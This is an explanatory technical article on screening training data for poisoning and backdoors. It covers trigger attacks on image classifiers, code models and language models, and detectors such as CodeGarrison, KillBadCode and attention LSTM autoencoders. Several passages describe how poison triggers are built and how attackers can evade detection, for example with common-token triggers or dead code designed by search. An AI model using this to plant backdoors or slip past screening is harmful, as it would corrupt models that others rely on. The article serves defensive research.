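# Detecting Poisoned Training Samples with Ensembles of Recurrent Networks and Autoencoders

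## What poisoned training data is and how a detector screens for it

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) took 8,000 training images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, stamped a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of some of them, relabelled every stamped image as a zero, and trained ordinary classifiers on the full set. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) read clean test digits with 94.8% accuracy, within a tenth of a percentage point of its score before the attack. When they stamped the square on test digits other than zero, the forest classified every one as a zero.

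Attackers have tried the same thing on working products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes three documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware-classification service VirusTotal. Attackers submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems kept updating on outside data. The taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Poisoning is easier when models learn from the open web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large web-scraped dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed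 to.

### Types of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. Khan and Abusaqer did this by label flipping, giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label and leaving the images unchanged. With 20% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour mostly intact. A backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the white square, so the attacker has to be able to alter the deployed model's inputs as well as its training data. General degradation shows up in a routine accuracy test, but targeted poisoning and backdoors usually don't, because an ordinary test set contains neither the attacker's chosen inputs nor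 the trigger.

Attackers also differ in whether they change a sample's label, its content, or both. Razmi and Xiong (2021) tested their detector against all three kinds of attack in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*. A clean-label poison has altered content but a label that a human reader would still call correct. It suits an attacker who can't control the labels. In malware classification, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures supply the label.

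A correctly labelled image can still do harm. One attack of this kind, feature collision, slightly changes the pixels of an image until a neural network's internal description of it nearly matches that of the target image. Training then places the target on the poison's side of the boundary between classes. People are bad at spotting such images. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons with altered content and intact labels.

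### What each side knows and controls

A claim about a detector means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker and defender may each know and do. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical one in *SCR*. The attacker is a malicious contributor who can modify some of the training images and, where the attack needs it, their labels, but has no control over the victim model (the model that will learn from the data) or how its owner trains it.

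Attackers also differ in how much they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box for anything in between. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, some attackers know the exact pretrained network that the victim will fine-tune, and others know only its architecture and training procedure. The seven attacks they tested all predate their detector, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the defence and tailors the poison to it is much harder to defend against.

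Yang and colleagues assume a defender who has the entire training set and controls how the model is trained, but does not know whether the set is poisoned or, if it is, the amount and type of poison, the trigger or the target class. Most proposals also give the defender some trusted data, though the amount varies. Yang and colleagues use 30 clean samples per class by default. Han and colleagues use 22 verified images in their standard setting, two of which are known poisons. The stronger of Razmi and Xiong's two detectors needs no clean reference set.

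### Screening, step by step

Screening means scoring the training samples and removing the suspicious ones before the victim model trains on them. The detector first represents each sample as a list of numbers. Han and colleagues pass every image through a network that they trained on a different image collection, which yields 256 numbers per image. Yang and colleagues instead train a classifier on the suspect data, including the backdoored samples, and use the activations of one of its later layers. Later steps cannot recover information that the representation leaves out. For example, Razmi and Xiong missed flipped labels when they scored samples only by how well a network could rebuild their content, because flipping a label does not change the content. They caught the flipped labels after adding a term for how badly the label fitted.

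Next comes a suspicion score. Han and colleagues compare each image with their verified ones, which carry a 1 if poisoned and a 0 if clean, and take a weighted average of those marks. The weight of a verified image grows exponentially with its similarity to the image under inspection:

score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ · similarity(x, xⱼ))

Here gⱼ is the mark of verified image j, and τ, a constant fixed in advance, sets how strongly the nearest matches dominate. The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that x is poisoned.

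A detector typically uses a threshold on the scores to decide which samples to flag. Han and colleagues remove every sample that scores 0.5 or above. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off from the scores of their trusted clean samples, so that about 1% of clean samples would exceed it if their statistical assumptions hold. Razmi and Xiong avoid a fixed cut-off by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treating one group as clean and the other as poisoned. The defender then deletes the flagged samples and trains the victim model on the rest. Screening can be fast. Han and colleagues screen 50,000 images in four minutes once they have the feature network.

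### Measuring whether it worked

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and it depends on how common poison is. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector that flags all 500 and has a false alarm rate of 1% also flags 495 clean images, so its precision is about one half.

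The attack success rate describes the trained victim model, not the detector. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. For a targeted attack on a single input, it is the share of repeated trials in which the model gives the attacker's answer. Availability poisoning has no such rate, so the measure is the model's loss of accuracy.

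Han and colleagues' results on the Bullseye Polytope attack show how much these measures can differ. This clean-label targeted attack surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space. Each of the 20 trials put 500 poisons among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels. The first three columns are calculated from the average counts across these trials.

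| Defence | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 100% | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 99% | 0.7% | 60% | 0% | 93.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 35% | 0.4% | 48% | 0% | 93.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 17% | 1.8% | 8% | 35% | 92.4% |
| EPIC | 96% | 18% | 5% | 15% | 94.6% |

EPIC, which drops samples that affect the model differently from the rest during training, found 481 of the 500 poisons on average, but the attack still succeeded in three of 20 trials. Deep k-NN, which flags a sample when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours, found only 176 poisons, yet the attack never succeeded. Three successes are too few to rank the two detectors, and because EPIC discards samples during training, some poisons may have affected the model before they were removed. It is clearer that Deep k-NN stopped an attack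 that had worked every time without a defence, even though it missed nearly two-thirds of the poisons. This is probably because the poisons in this attack work together and too few were left.

In one of the attacks Razmi and Xiong tested, many of the poisoned images barely differed from the originals. Their detector missed these and scored poorly on F1, a combined measure of precision and detection rate. But a victim model trained on the filtered data kept nearly its original accuracy, because the missed poisons were harmless. Conversely, a detector with a high detection rate can still miss enough of a large batch of poison for the attack to succeed, if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples and not on their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found this for language models.

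Detection figures measure how well a detector separates poisoned samples from clean ones, but only the attack success rate after retraining shows that the defence worked. That rate should be reported with clean accuracy, because a model can resist a backdoor simply by performing badly on everything. On four backdoor attacks, Han and colleagues found that a defence named FLARE cut attack success to between 5% and 10%, but the victim model was right only about half the time on clean images. The goal, as *TraceGuard* (2026) states it, is to remove enough poison to suppress the attacker's behaviour while keeping as much clean data as possible. Yang and colleagues report results for both parts of this goal. Across twelve attacks, their average detection rate was above 99.5% on each of three image datasets, with false alarms below 2%. After retraining, the average attack success rate was under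 1%, and overall clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what a defender would get by removing exactly the poisoned samples.

### Finding poison and tolerating it

The literature often conflates two tasks that need different evidence: finding the poisoned samples in another model's training set, and building a classifier that stays accurate when its own training labels are poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish them as "training data sanitization" and "robust training". Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group both under training-time defences, which they describe as methods that filter out samples and loss functions from research on noisy labels that limit how much any one doubtful sample can affect the model.

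The results of Khan and Abusaqer show why the difference between tolerating poisoned data and detecting it matters. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, their random forest lost less than one point of accuracy, without anyone identifying a flipped label. A defender who wanted to clean the data for another model would still not know which labels to fix or remove. Tolerance of one kind of poison also does not carry over to another, since the same type of forest learned the white-square backdoor perfectly. The best-known ensemble of recurrent networks and autoencoders, built to detect electricity theft, is a tolerant classifier, so its accuracy is not a detection rate for poisoned samples.

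Some detectors have to tolerate poison as well as find it, because a defender without clean data must train the detector on the contaminated set. Razmi and Xiong handle this by stopping part of the training early, before the network fits the unusual samples. They still judge the outcome by the poisons found and by the accuracy of a separate victim model, as a claim about screening requires.

### Why sequences invite recurrent detectors

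Most of the evidence so far comes from images and may not transfer to other kinds of data. Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoor defences target image classifiers and that some well-known screening methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Unlike photographs, electricity-meter readings, network traffic, source code and text come in an order that carries meaning. Shuffling a household's meter readings for one day leaves the total unchanged but removes the evening peak. A line of code may make sense only with a variable defined forty lines earlier. A detector that works from totals and averages cannot use information carried by the order.

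Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The two common types, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), use gates to control how much of the memory to keep at each step. This memory makes them a natural candidate when the evidence of tampering spreads over several steps, as it may with the triggers that Wang and Luan list for time series (patterns in timing or phase) and for language (unusual syntax, or a recurring form of instruction). The memory helps only if the poison disturbs the order of the sequence, but Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on networked industrial equipment, that a realistic manipulation of data for anomaly detection should preserve the data's consistency over time.

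Industry already uses LSTM detectors to monitor sensor readings and network traffic, but mostly to find faults and intrusions in a running system. Alsaidlani and colleagues distinguish false data injection, which alters live readings, from poisoning, which corrupts the training set. If a network detects injection well, that does not necessarily mean it can screen for poisoning. An attacker can also use injected readings to poison a detector. Operators often retrain the attack detectors of industrial control systems on recent operating data to keep up with gradual drift in the plant. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during that period, so that the retrained detector accepts them as normal and misses the real attack.

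## Recurrent networks trained to recognise poisoned samples

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the network updates at each step. Each step processes one item, such as a meter reading, a network packet or a token (a word, name or symbol in text or code). After the last step, the detector converts the hidden state into a suspicion score. The GRU and the LSTM calculate the update differently.

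### How the GRU and the LSTM update their memory

At step t, a GRU takes the current input xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and computes:

Update gate: zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

Reset gate: rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

Candidate state: h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h)

New state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Training determines the weights W and U and the offsets b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate is the content the network could write into memory at this step, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate mixes the old state with the candidate. When z is close to 0, the old state passes through almost unchanged, so a token near the start of a function can still affect the score at the end. Some textbooks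 and software libraries swap z and 1 − z.

Take a GRU whose state is a single number, with no offsets, a previous state of 0.8 and an input of 1. Suppose training has produced W_z = 1, U_z = 0.5, W_r = −2, U_r = 1, W_h = −1 and U_h = 1. Then:

z = σ(1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = σ(1.4) = 0.802

r = σ(−2 + 0.8) = σ(−1.2) = 0.231

h̃ = tanh(−1 + 0.231 × 0.8) = tanh(−0.815) = −0.672

h = 0.198 × 0.8 + 0.802 × (−0.672) = −0.381

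The input has changed the memory from 0.8 to −0.38. If the update gate had been 0.05, the same candidate would have lowered the memory only to 0.73.

An LSTM has a second memory, the cell state c, and three gates: forget (f), input (i) and output (o). Each gate has the same form as the GRU's update gate, with its own weights. The rest is:

c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

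hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

A GRU updates its state by taking a weighted average of the old state and new content, so adding more new content leaves less of the old. An LSTM sets the two weights separately, so it can add to its memory without erasing anything, and its output gate can hold back stored content until a later step. An LSTM needs about a third more weights than a GRU with a state of the same size.

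### From memory to a suspicion score

One way to score a sample is to train a classifier. One more layer, σ(w·h_T + b), converts the final state h_T into an estimated probability that the sample is poisoned. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer on samples already labelled clean or poisoned. The defender therefore needs examples of poisoned samples, and the classifier learns whatever separates those examples from the clean ones.

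The alternative is to train the network on clean data alone to predict the next step, and to use its error as the score. For sensor readings, this can be the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual value. For tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A model that gives each actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Scoring samples by perplexity requires no poisoned examples, but the score measures how unusual a sample is rather than whether it is poisoned. Rare but legitimate code can score high, and poison built from common phrases can score low.

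### CodeGarrison

In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) present CodeGarrison, a classifier that detects poisoned Java code. Their main dataset contains 250,000 distinct snippets. They left half of them clean and altered 31,250 with each of four techniques.

All four techniques aim to leave the program working as before. DAMP uses the gradients of the model under attack to find the new variable name or unused line that most changes the model's prediction. MHM proposes renamings at random and keeps or rejects each one according to the model's output. ALERT draws its replacement names from a language model so that they look natural to a programmer. CodeFooler, which Ghannoum and Ghafari adapted from an attack on ordinary text, renames methods, parameters and variables, but often gives them long or meaningless names. In one of Ghannoum and Ghafari's examples,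 renaming the variable "array" to "ordered list" was enough to make a model that guesses what a function does change its answer from "count" to "sort".

CodeGarrison uses three existing tools to convert each code snippet into embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture its content. Code2Vec works from paths through the code's syntax tree. CodeBERT is a transformer, a network that relates all the tokens to one another, and produces 768 numbers. FastText works from fragments of words. CodeGarrison joins the three embeddings into one vector and adds Code2Vec's ten best guesses at the function's name. Convolution layers, which slide small filters along the vector, extract local patterns. Their flattened output passes through three GRU layers of 256 units each and two dense layers, and a final layer gives the probabilities of "clean" and "poisoned".

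On the 10% of the data kept for testing, the detector's accuracy was 94.0% and its detection rate was 93.3%. When Ghannoum and Ghafari retrained it on the three embeddings without the name guesses, accuracy rose to 95.0%. CodeBERT's embedding accounts for most of the performance, since it gave 92.5% accuracy alone, compared with 81.6% for Code2Vec's and 79.2% for FastText's. The Code2Vec and FastText versions still found more than 92% of the poisoned samples, but their accuracy and detection rates imply that they also flagged roughly a third of the clean ones.

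A defender rarely has samples of the attack in use. To imitate this, Ghannoum and Ghafari retrained CodeGarrison four times, leaving out one technique each time, and tested it on 3,000 new snippets poisoned with the omitted technique and 3,000 clean ones. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy and detection rates.

| Technique | Accuracy, technique in training | Accuracy, technique held out | Detection rate, held out | False alarm rate, held out |
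|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 93.1% | 92.5% | 91.1% | 6% |
| MHM | 95.5% | 95.1% | 96.8% | 7% |
| ALERT | 94.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 7% |
| CodeFooler | 90.3% | 60.9% | 77.0% | 55% |

Leaving DAMP, MHM or ALERT out of training made almost no difference. These three may leave similar traces, since each searches for a change that alters a code model's output, and training on two of them may prepare the detector for the third. Without CodeFooler in training, the detector was not much better than chance.

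Ghannoum and Ghafari's explanation is that CodeFooler barely changes the embeddings. In their plots, the Code2Vec vectors of a clean snippet and a CodeFooler snippet nearly coincide, while those of a DAMP pair clearly differ. This explanation must be incomplete, because the detector reached 90.3% when its training data included CodeFooler. The embeddings must contain some trace of the attack, though probably a fainter one than the other techniques leave, and a classifier needs labelled examples to find it.

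The 55% false alarm rate is harder to explain. A classifier trained without CodeFooler's samples should miss them, but there is no obvious reason for it to flag more clean code. The other three versions flagged only 6% or 7% of clean code. Ghannoum and Ghafari do not explain the difference.

CodeFooler's samples were the hardest to detect, even though its names look strange to a reader, while ALERT's samples were easy to detect despite their natural-looking names. A programmer would probably rank the attacks the other way round. Every detector that judges samples one by one can use only the traces that survive in its features, whether or not a person would notice them.

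### Weighing the CodeGarrison results

CodeGarrison is weak evidence that recurrence itself helps to detect poisoned samples. Its GRU layers step through a flattened feature vector, whose positions have no natural order, unlike lines of code. CodeBERT, which is not recurrent, has already handled the order of the tokens. Ghannoum and Ghafari say the GRU beat a plain recurrent network and an LSTM in accuracy and training efficiency, but they give no figures, and their ablation removes input features, never the recurrent layers. A version with only convolution and dense layers might do as well.

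The "poison" is also unusual because DAMP, MHM and ALERT are tools for making adversarial examples, inputs that cause an already trained model to make a mistake, and CodeFooler descends from another such tool. A poisoned sample has to change what a model learns, which adversarial code won't necessarily do, and these tools need not leave any common trigger for a victim model to learn. Ghannoum and Ghafari did not train a victim model on the data before and after filtering, so they have no attack success rate to report. Half the samples in their test sets are poisoned, which makes the detector's precision higher than it would be if poisoned samples were rarer.

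The paper's numbers conflict in several places. For the test with CodeFooler held out, it gives an accuracy of 60.9% in one table and 68.6% in the discussion. The lower figure fits the reported precision, the detection rate and the average of 85.6% across the four attacks. The counts of correct and incorrect decisions on the test data total 40,000 samples, but a tenth of the main dataset is 25,000.

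A more serious conflict is in the reported accuracy of ONION, the only rival detector in the comparison. The results table lists it as 89% to 91%, which would put CodeGarrison one to five percentage points ahead. The summary of the same experiment lists it as 42% to 54%, which would make the lead much larger.

### ONION and detection by perplexity

ONION was designed for ordinary text. It removes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity of the sentence falls:

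suspicion of word i = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. If an attacker has inserted an out-of-place trigger word, deleting it should make the sentence easier to predict. The score uses a language model's prediction error, so it would work the same way with an LSTM, although the recent studies on code use transformers or simple word counts.

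Two groups found that ONION works badly on code. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of several code datasets with backdoors. The triggers were odd tokens, renamed variables or lines of dead code, which don't affect what the program does. On a dataset for finding software defects, ONION detected 25% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged 69% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random. In one snippet, deleting ordinary tokens such as "static" lowered the perplexity, while deleting any single trigger token raised it.

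Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, tested ONION on four Python datasets with dead code in 5% of the samples. Its F1 score was between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on the language model and on how they split the code into tokens. Flagging every sample would give an F1 score of about 0.095. Neither group used the renaming tools from the CodeGarrison study, so their results are not directly comparable with that study's. They do make the lower of its two sets of ONION figures easier to believe.

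Both groups kept perplexity and changed the unit of comparison. Tsai and colleagues score whole lines, because a line of code usually does one job and dead code tends to fill complete lines. They flag any line whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its file. This raised F1 to 0.28, which is still low, perhaps because many clean files also contain one line that stands out. F1 fell to 0.19 when they used a search algorithm to design dead code to evade the rule.

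Sun and colleagues pool the evidence across the dataset. Their method, KillBadCode, works as follows:

1. Train a small language model on about 2,000 clean snippets. The model predicts each token from only the few tokens before it.
2. Delete each token of each suspect snippet in turn and record any fall in the model's prediction error.
3. Add up these falls for each distinct token over all the snippets.
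4. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and remove every sample that contains one.

An ordinary token such as "hex" can look more suspicious than the trigger "rb" in one snippet, but the attacker has to repeat the trigger, so "rb" looks far more suspicious over the whole dataset. KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of task and attack. Sun and colleagues report an average false alarm rate of 8.3%, with individual results from 0.5% to 23%. With 1% of samples poisoned, an 8.3% false alarm rate means discarding about eight clean samples for each poisoned one, so the precision of around 90% reported in the same paper can't be right.

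Unlike Ghannoum and Ghafari, they retrained victim models on the filtered data. For a model that recognises duplicated code, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4%, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on clean data. On defect detection it fell from 99% to 34%. This is close to the 31% for a model trained on clean data, which gives the attacker's answer that often because it makes many mistakes. Accuracy on clean code changed by less than one percentage point in both cases.

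Sun and colleagues also tried larger language models in place of the simple one. On one of the attacks, the simple model detected 100% of the poisoned samples with 3.8% false alarms. CodeBERT detected 60% with 65% false alarms, and CodeLlama, a much larger transformer, detected them all but also flagged 93% of the clean samples. They explain that a transformer predicts from wider context, so one strange token hardly affects it, while the simple model uses only the neighbouring tokens, so its error jumps. Long memory, the main attraction of a GRU or LSTM, may therefore be a handicap for this type of trigger, although nobody in these studies tested a recurrent model in that role.

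KillBadCode, too, can miss poisoned samples, depending on how it divides code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues replaced their tokenizer with CodeBERT's, which cuts code into larger pieces, the average detection rate on the defect dataset fell from 100% to 8% because the triggers no longer stood out as separate tokens. An attacker could also choose a very common token as the trigger to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues tried "get", which appears in 61% of the snippets in their Python dataset. This kept the perplexity low, but the backdoor hardly worked because the model also learned from thousands of clean snippets containing "get".

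### Training on poison the defender makes

A classifier needs labelled poisoned samples to train on, and a defender can produce some. CodeGarrison's results suggest that a detector trained on samples from one set of poisoning tools may not work on samples from another, but that depends on which features the classifier uses. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Textual Backdoor Defense Method Based on Deep Feature Classification*, trained a classifier that transferred well between different triggers by taking its features from a model that had learned both the attacker's backdoor and one they had planted themselves.

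This method assumes a defender who has a small set of clean text and suspects which class the attacker is targeting. The defender adds a trigger word ("comparatively" in the experiments) to some of the clean samples and labels them with the suspected class. They then train a language model on the suspect data, the clean samples and the samples they poisoned. Finally, they extract the model's internal features for the known clean and known poisoned samples, train a linear classifier to tell them apart, and use it to screen the suspect data.

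The attackers in their experiments altered characters, inserted a rare word or inserted a whole sentence, so none of the triggers matched "comparatively". The classifier detected the poisoned samples well on film reviews and hate speech. On the reviews, it reached an F1 of 100% for inserted sentences with one of the two language models. This is probably because the language model learns the same shortcut from a trigger to the target class with both kinds of poison, and its internal features reflect that shortcut more than the wording. CodeGarrison's three embedding tools had not learned a link from a trigger to a target class, so their embeddings do not contain a shortcut that different triggers could share.

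The method requires the defender to train a model on the suspect data before screening it, and to guess the target class correctly. It also depends on a trigger that the model can learn as a shortcut. The attackers poisoned a fairly large share of the data, 10% of the reviews and 2% of the hate speech set.

### Poisoned code without a trigger

Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies one such attack on models that write Python from plain-English descriptions. The attacker replaces secure code in the training set with vulnerable code that does the same job, and leaves the description unchanged. The poisoned samples are valid programs with no strange names or dead code.

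She trained three code models on datasets in which 5% to 20% of the samples were poisoned, then applied two standard detection methods to the models' internal features. Spectral signatures flags samples that lie far out along the directions in which the features vary most. Activation clustering divides the samples into two groups and labels one as poisoned. The best F1 scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both at a 20% poisoning rate, which she considers unrealistically high. On CodeBERT, spectral signatures never exceeded an F1 of 0.07.

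CodeGarrison's most useful embedding also came from CodeBERT. The two results are compatible because CodeGarrison learned from labelled examples, while Improta used methods without labels and first fine-tuned CodeBERT on the poisoned data. A classifier trained on labelled examples might still find a difference in these samples, but CodeGarrison's accuracy on renamed variables gives no reason to expect it.

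Semgrep, a static analysis tool that compares code with a list of known unsafe patterns, did better. It needs no trained model and searches directly for the vulnerability that the attacker wants to spread. At 5% poison it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and flagged 80 clean ones, for an F1 of 0.40. At 20% its F1 was 0.70, though it missed 91 of the 240 poisoned samples.

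## Autoencoders with attention and the reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses a sample, rebuilds it, and scores it by the reconstruction error, whereas perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the sample. Reconstruction error works for images and tables as well as sequences, and the network can train without poisoned examples.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder f turns a sample x into a code z = f(x), which is a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder g turns the code back into a full-size sample x̂ = g(z). The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The reconstruction error is the distance between the sample and its rebuilt version, usually squared:

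error(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Training adjusts both parts to make the average error over the N training samples as small as possible:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

*Autoencoder-based time series anomaly detection for ATLAS Liquid Argon calorimeter data quality* (2025) uses this loss for an LSTM autoencoder that looks for faulty periods in the readings of a particle detector. The autoencoder was trained only on data from periods that the ATLAS experiment had certified as good. It learns to rebuild good data, so a faulty period is likely to have a larger error.

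The reconstruction error is informative because the code is small. If the code had as many numbers as the sample, the network could copy its input and every error would be near zero. A day of half-hourly electricity readings has 48 numbers, so a code of five has room only for what ordinary days have in common, such as the height and time of the evening peak. If a household's meter reports zero from six to ten in the evening, the decoder will probably produce an evening peak anyway, and the error will be large. This is only a tendency, because the loss does not penalise the network for rebuilding strange samples well.

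### A linear example

Suppose every clean sample is a pair of equal numbers, so that the clean data lie on a diagonal line. The best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only the direction (1, 1). It stores the average of the two values and writes it out twice:

z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, x̂ = (z, z)

| Sample | Code | Rebuilt sample | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
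| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The point (1, −1) is close to the clean data but doesn't fit their pattern, so its reconstruction error is 1² + (−1)² = 2. The points (3, 3) and (100, 100) both have an error of 0, even if no clean value exceeds 2, because the error depends only on distance from the line y = x. An attacker could exploit this, since a single extreme point can shift a linear victim model a long way.

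In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such a network projects each sample onto a flat surface that runs through the data. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the surface, the rebuilt sample is xVVᵀ. Any point on the surface has the form a = cVᵀ, and because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

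aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The network reconstructs a exactly. The numbers in c can be arbitrarily large, so a can lie at any distance from the clean data.

Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes show this for the diagonal data with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The units that are active on the clean samples stay active further along the line, so the network still reconstructs points there perfectly. Bouman and Heskes observed similar behaviour in small networks trained on artificial points arranged in clusters and curves, and they report that a narrower bottleneck does not fix the problem.

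Now suppose that (2, 2) belongs to class A and an attacker relabels it as class B. Its reconstruction error stays 0 because the label is not an input to the network. An autoencoder that receives only the content of a sample cannot detect label flipping, whatever its size and whether or not it has attention. This is a serious gap. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that relabeling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail makes a spam filter significantly worse.

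### How attention works in an LSTM autoencoder

For sequences, the encoder and decoder can both be LSTMs. In the basic design, the encoder processes the whole sequence and passes its final state to the decoder, which reconstructs the sequence step by step. That one state has to represent the whole sequence, so detail from long sequences tends to get lost. With attention, the decoder can also use the encoder's states from all the earlier steps.

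Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues built a detector of this type in *Deep Auto-encoder-based Anomaly Detection of Electricity Theft Cyber-attacks in Smart Grids*. For a day of readings, it works roughly as follows:

1. The LSTM encoder reads the readings in order and produces a hidden state hₜ at each time step.
2. To produce output step k, a small network Γ compares each encoder state with the decoder's previous state dₖ₋₁ and gives it an alignment score, mₜ = Γ(hₜ, dₖ₋₁).
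3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: sₜ = exp(mₜ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ).
4. The context vector is the weighted sum of the encoder states, Σₜ sₜhₜ.
5. The decoder uses the context vector and its own state to produce output step k. The detector then repeats steps 2 to 5 for the next output.
6. The mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings is the suspicion score.

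Take a sequence of three time steps with alignment scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the encoder states are single numbers, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, the context is:

0.665 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.2 + 0.090 × (−0.5) = 0.60

An unweighted average of the three states would be 0.20. At the next output step, the decoder's state has changed, so Γ gives new scores. If these are 0, 1 and 2, the order of the weights reverses and the context becomes −0.20.

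Γ is trained with the rest of the network to lower the reconstruction error on clean data. A high weight therefore means that a time step is useful for rebuilding the sequence, not that it is suspicious. Attention may make anomalies harder to detect, because it opens a second path from input to output. If that path carries too much information, the network can copy anomalous samples as easily as ordinary ones. Takiddin and colleagues pass the attention layer's output through a further code layer, which should limit this copying.

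### What attention added in measured comparisons

Takiddin and colleagues used data from about 3,000 Irish homes to train five autoencoders on honest customers' readings, then tested them on customers held out of training. The Irish data contain no known thefts, so the researchers simulated them with six formulas. Two scale the readings down, one sets them to zero for at least four hours, one replaces them all with the day's average, one replaces them with random fractions of that average, and one reverses their order within the day. The variational models in the table encode each sample as a probability distribution instead of a single code.

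| Autoencoder | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, no recurrence | 81% | 15% |
| Simple, LSTM | 85% | 13% |
| Variational, no recurrence | 88% | 11% |
| Variational, LSTM | 91% | 7% |
| LSTM with attention | 94% | 5% |

The attention model's detection rate for thefts was nine percentage points higher than the simple LSTM version's, and its false positive rate was eight points lower. On reversed days, where the readings are genuine but in the wrong order, detection rose from 83% to 93%. But the attention model also had three encoder layers instead of two, a different training algorithm and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

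The rates in the paper's table are doubtful because they disagree with its plot of each model's detection rate against its false alarm rate at different cut-offs. On that curve, the attention model detects about 70% of thefts at a false alarm rate of 5%, and reaches 94% only at a false alarm rate of about 25%. The curve uses validation data and the table uses test data, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both rank the five models in the same order, so the ranking is more credible than the rates. The paper also used the curve to set the cut-offs, which requires examples of theft, so the finished detector depended on such examples even though the network's weights did not.

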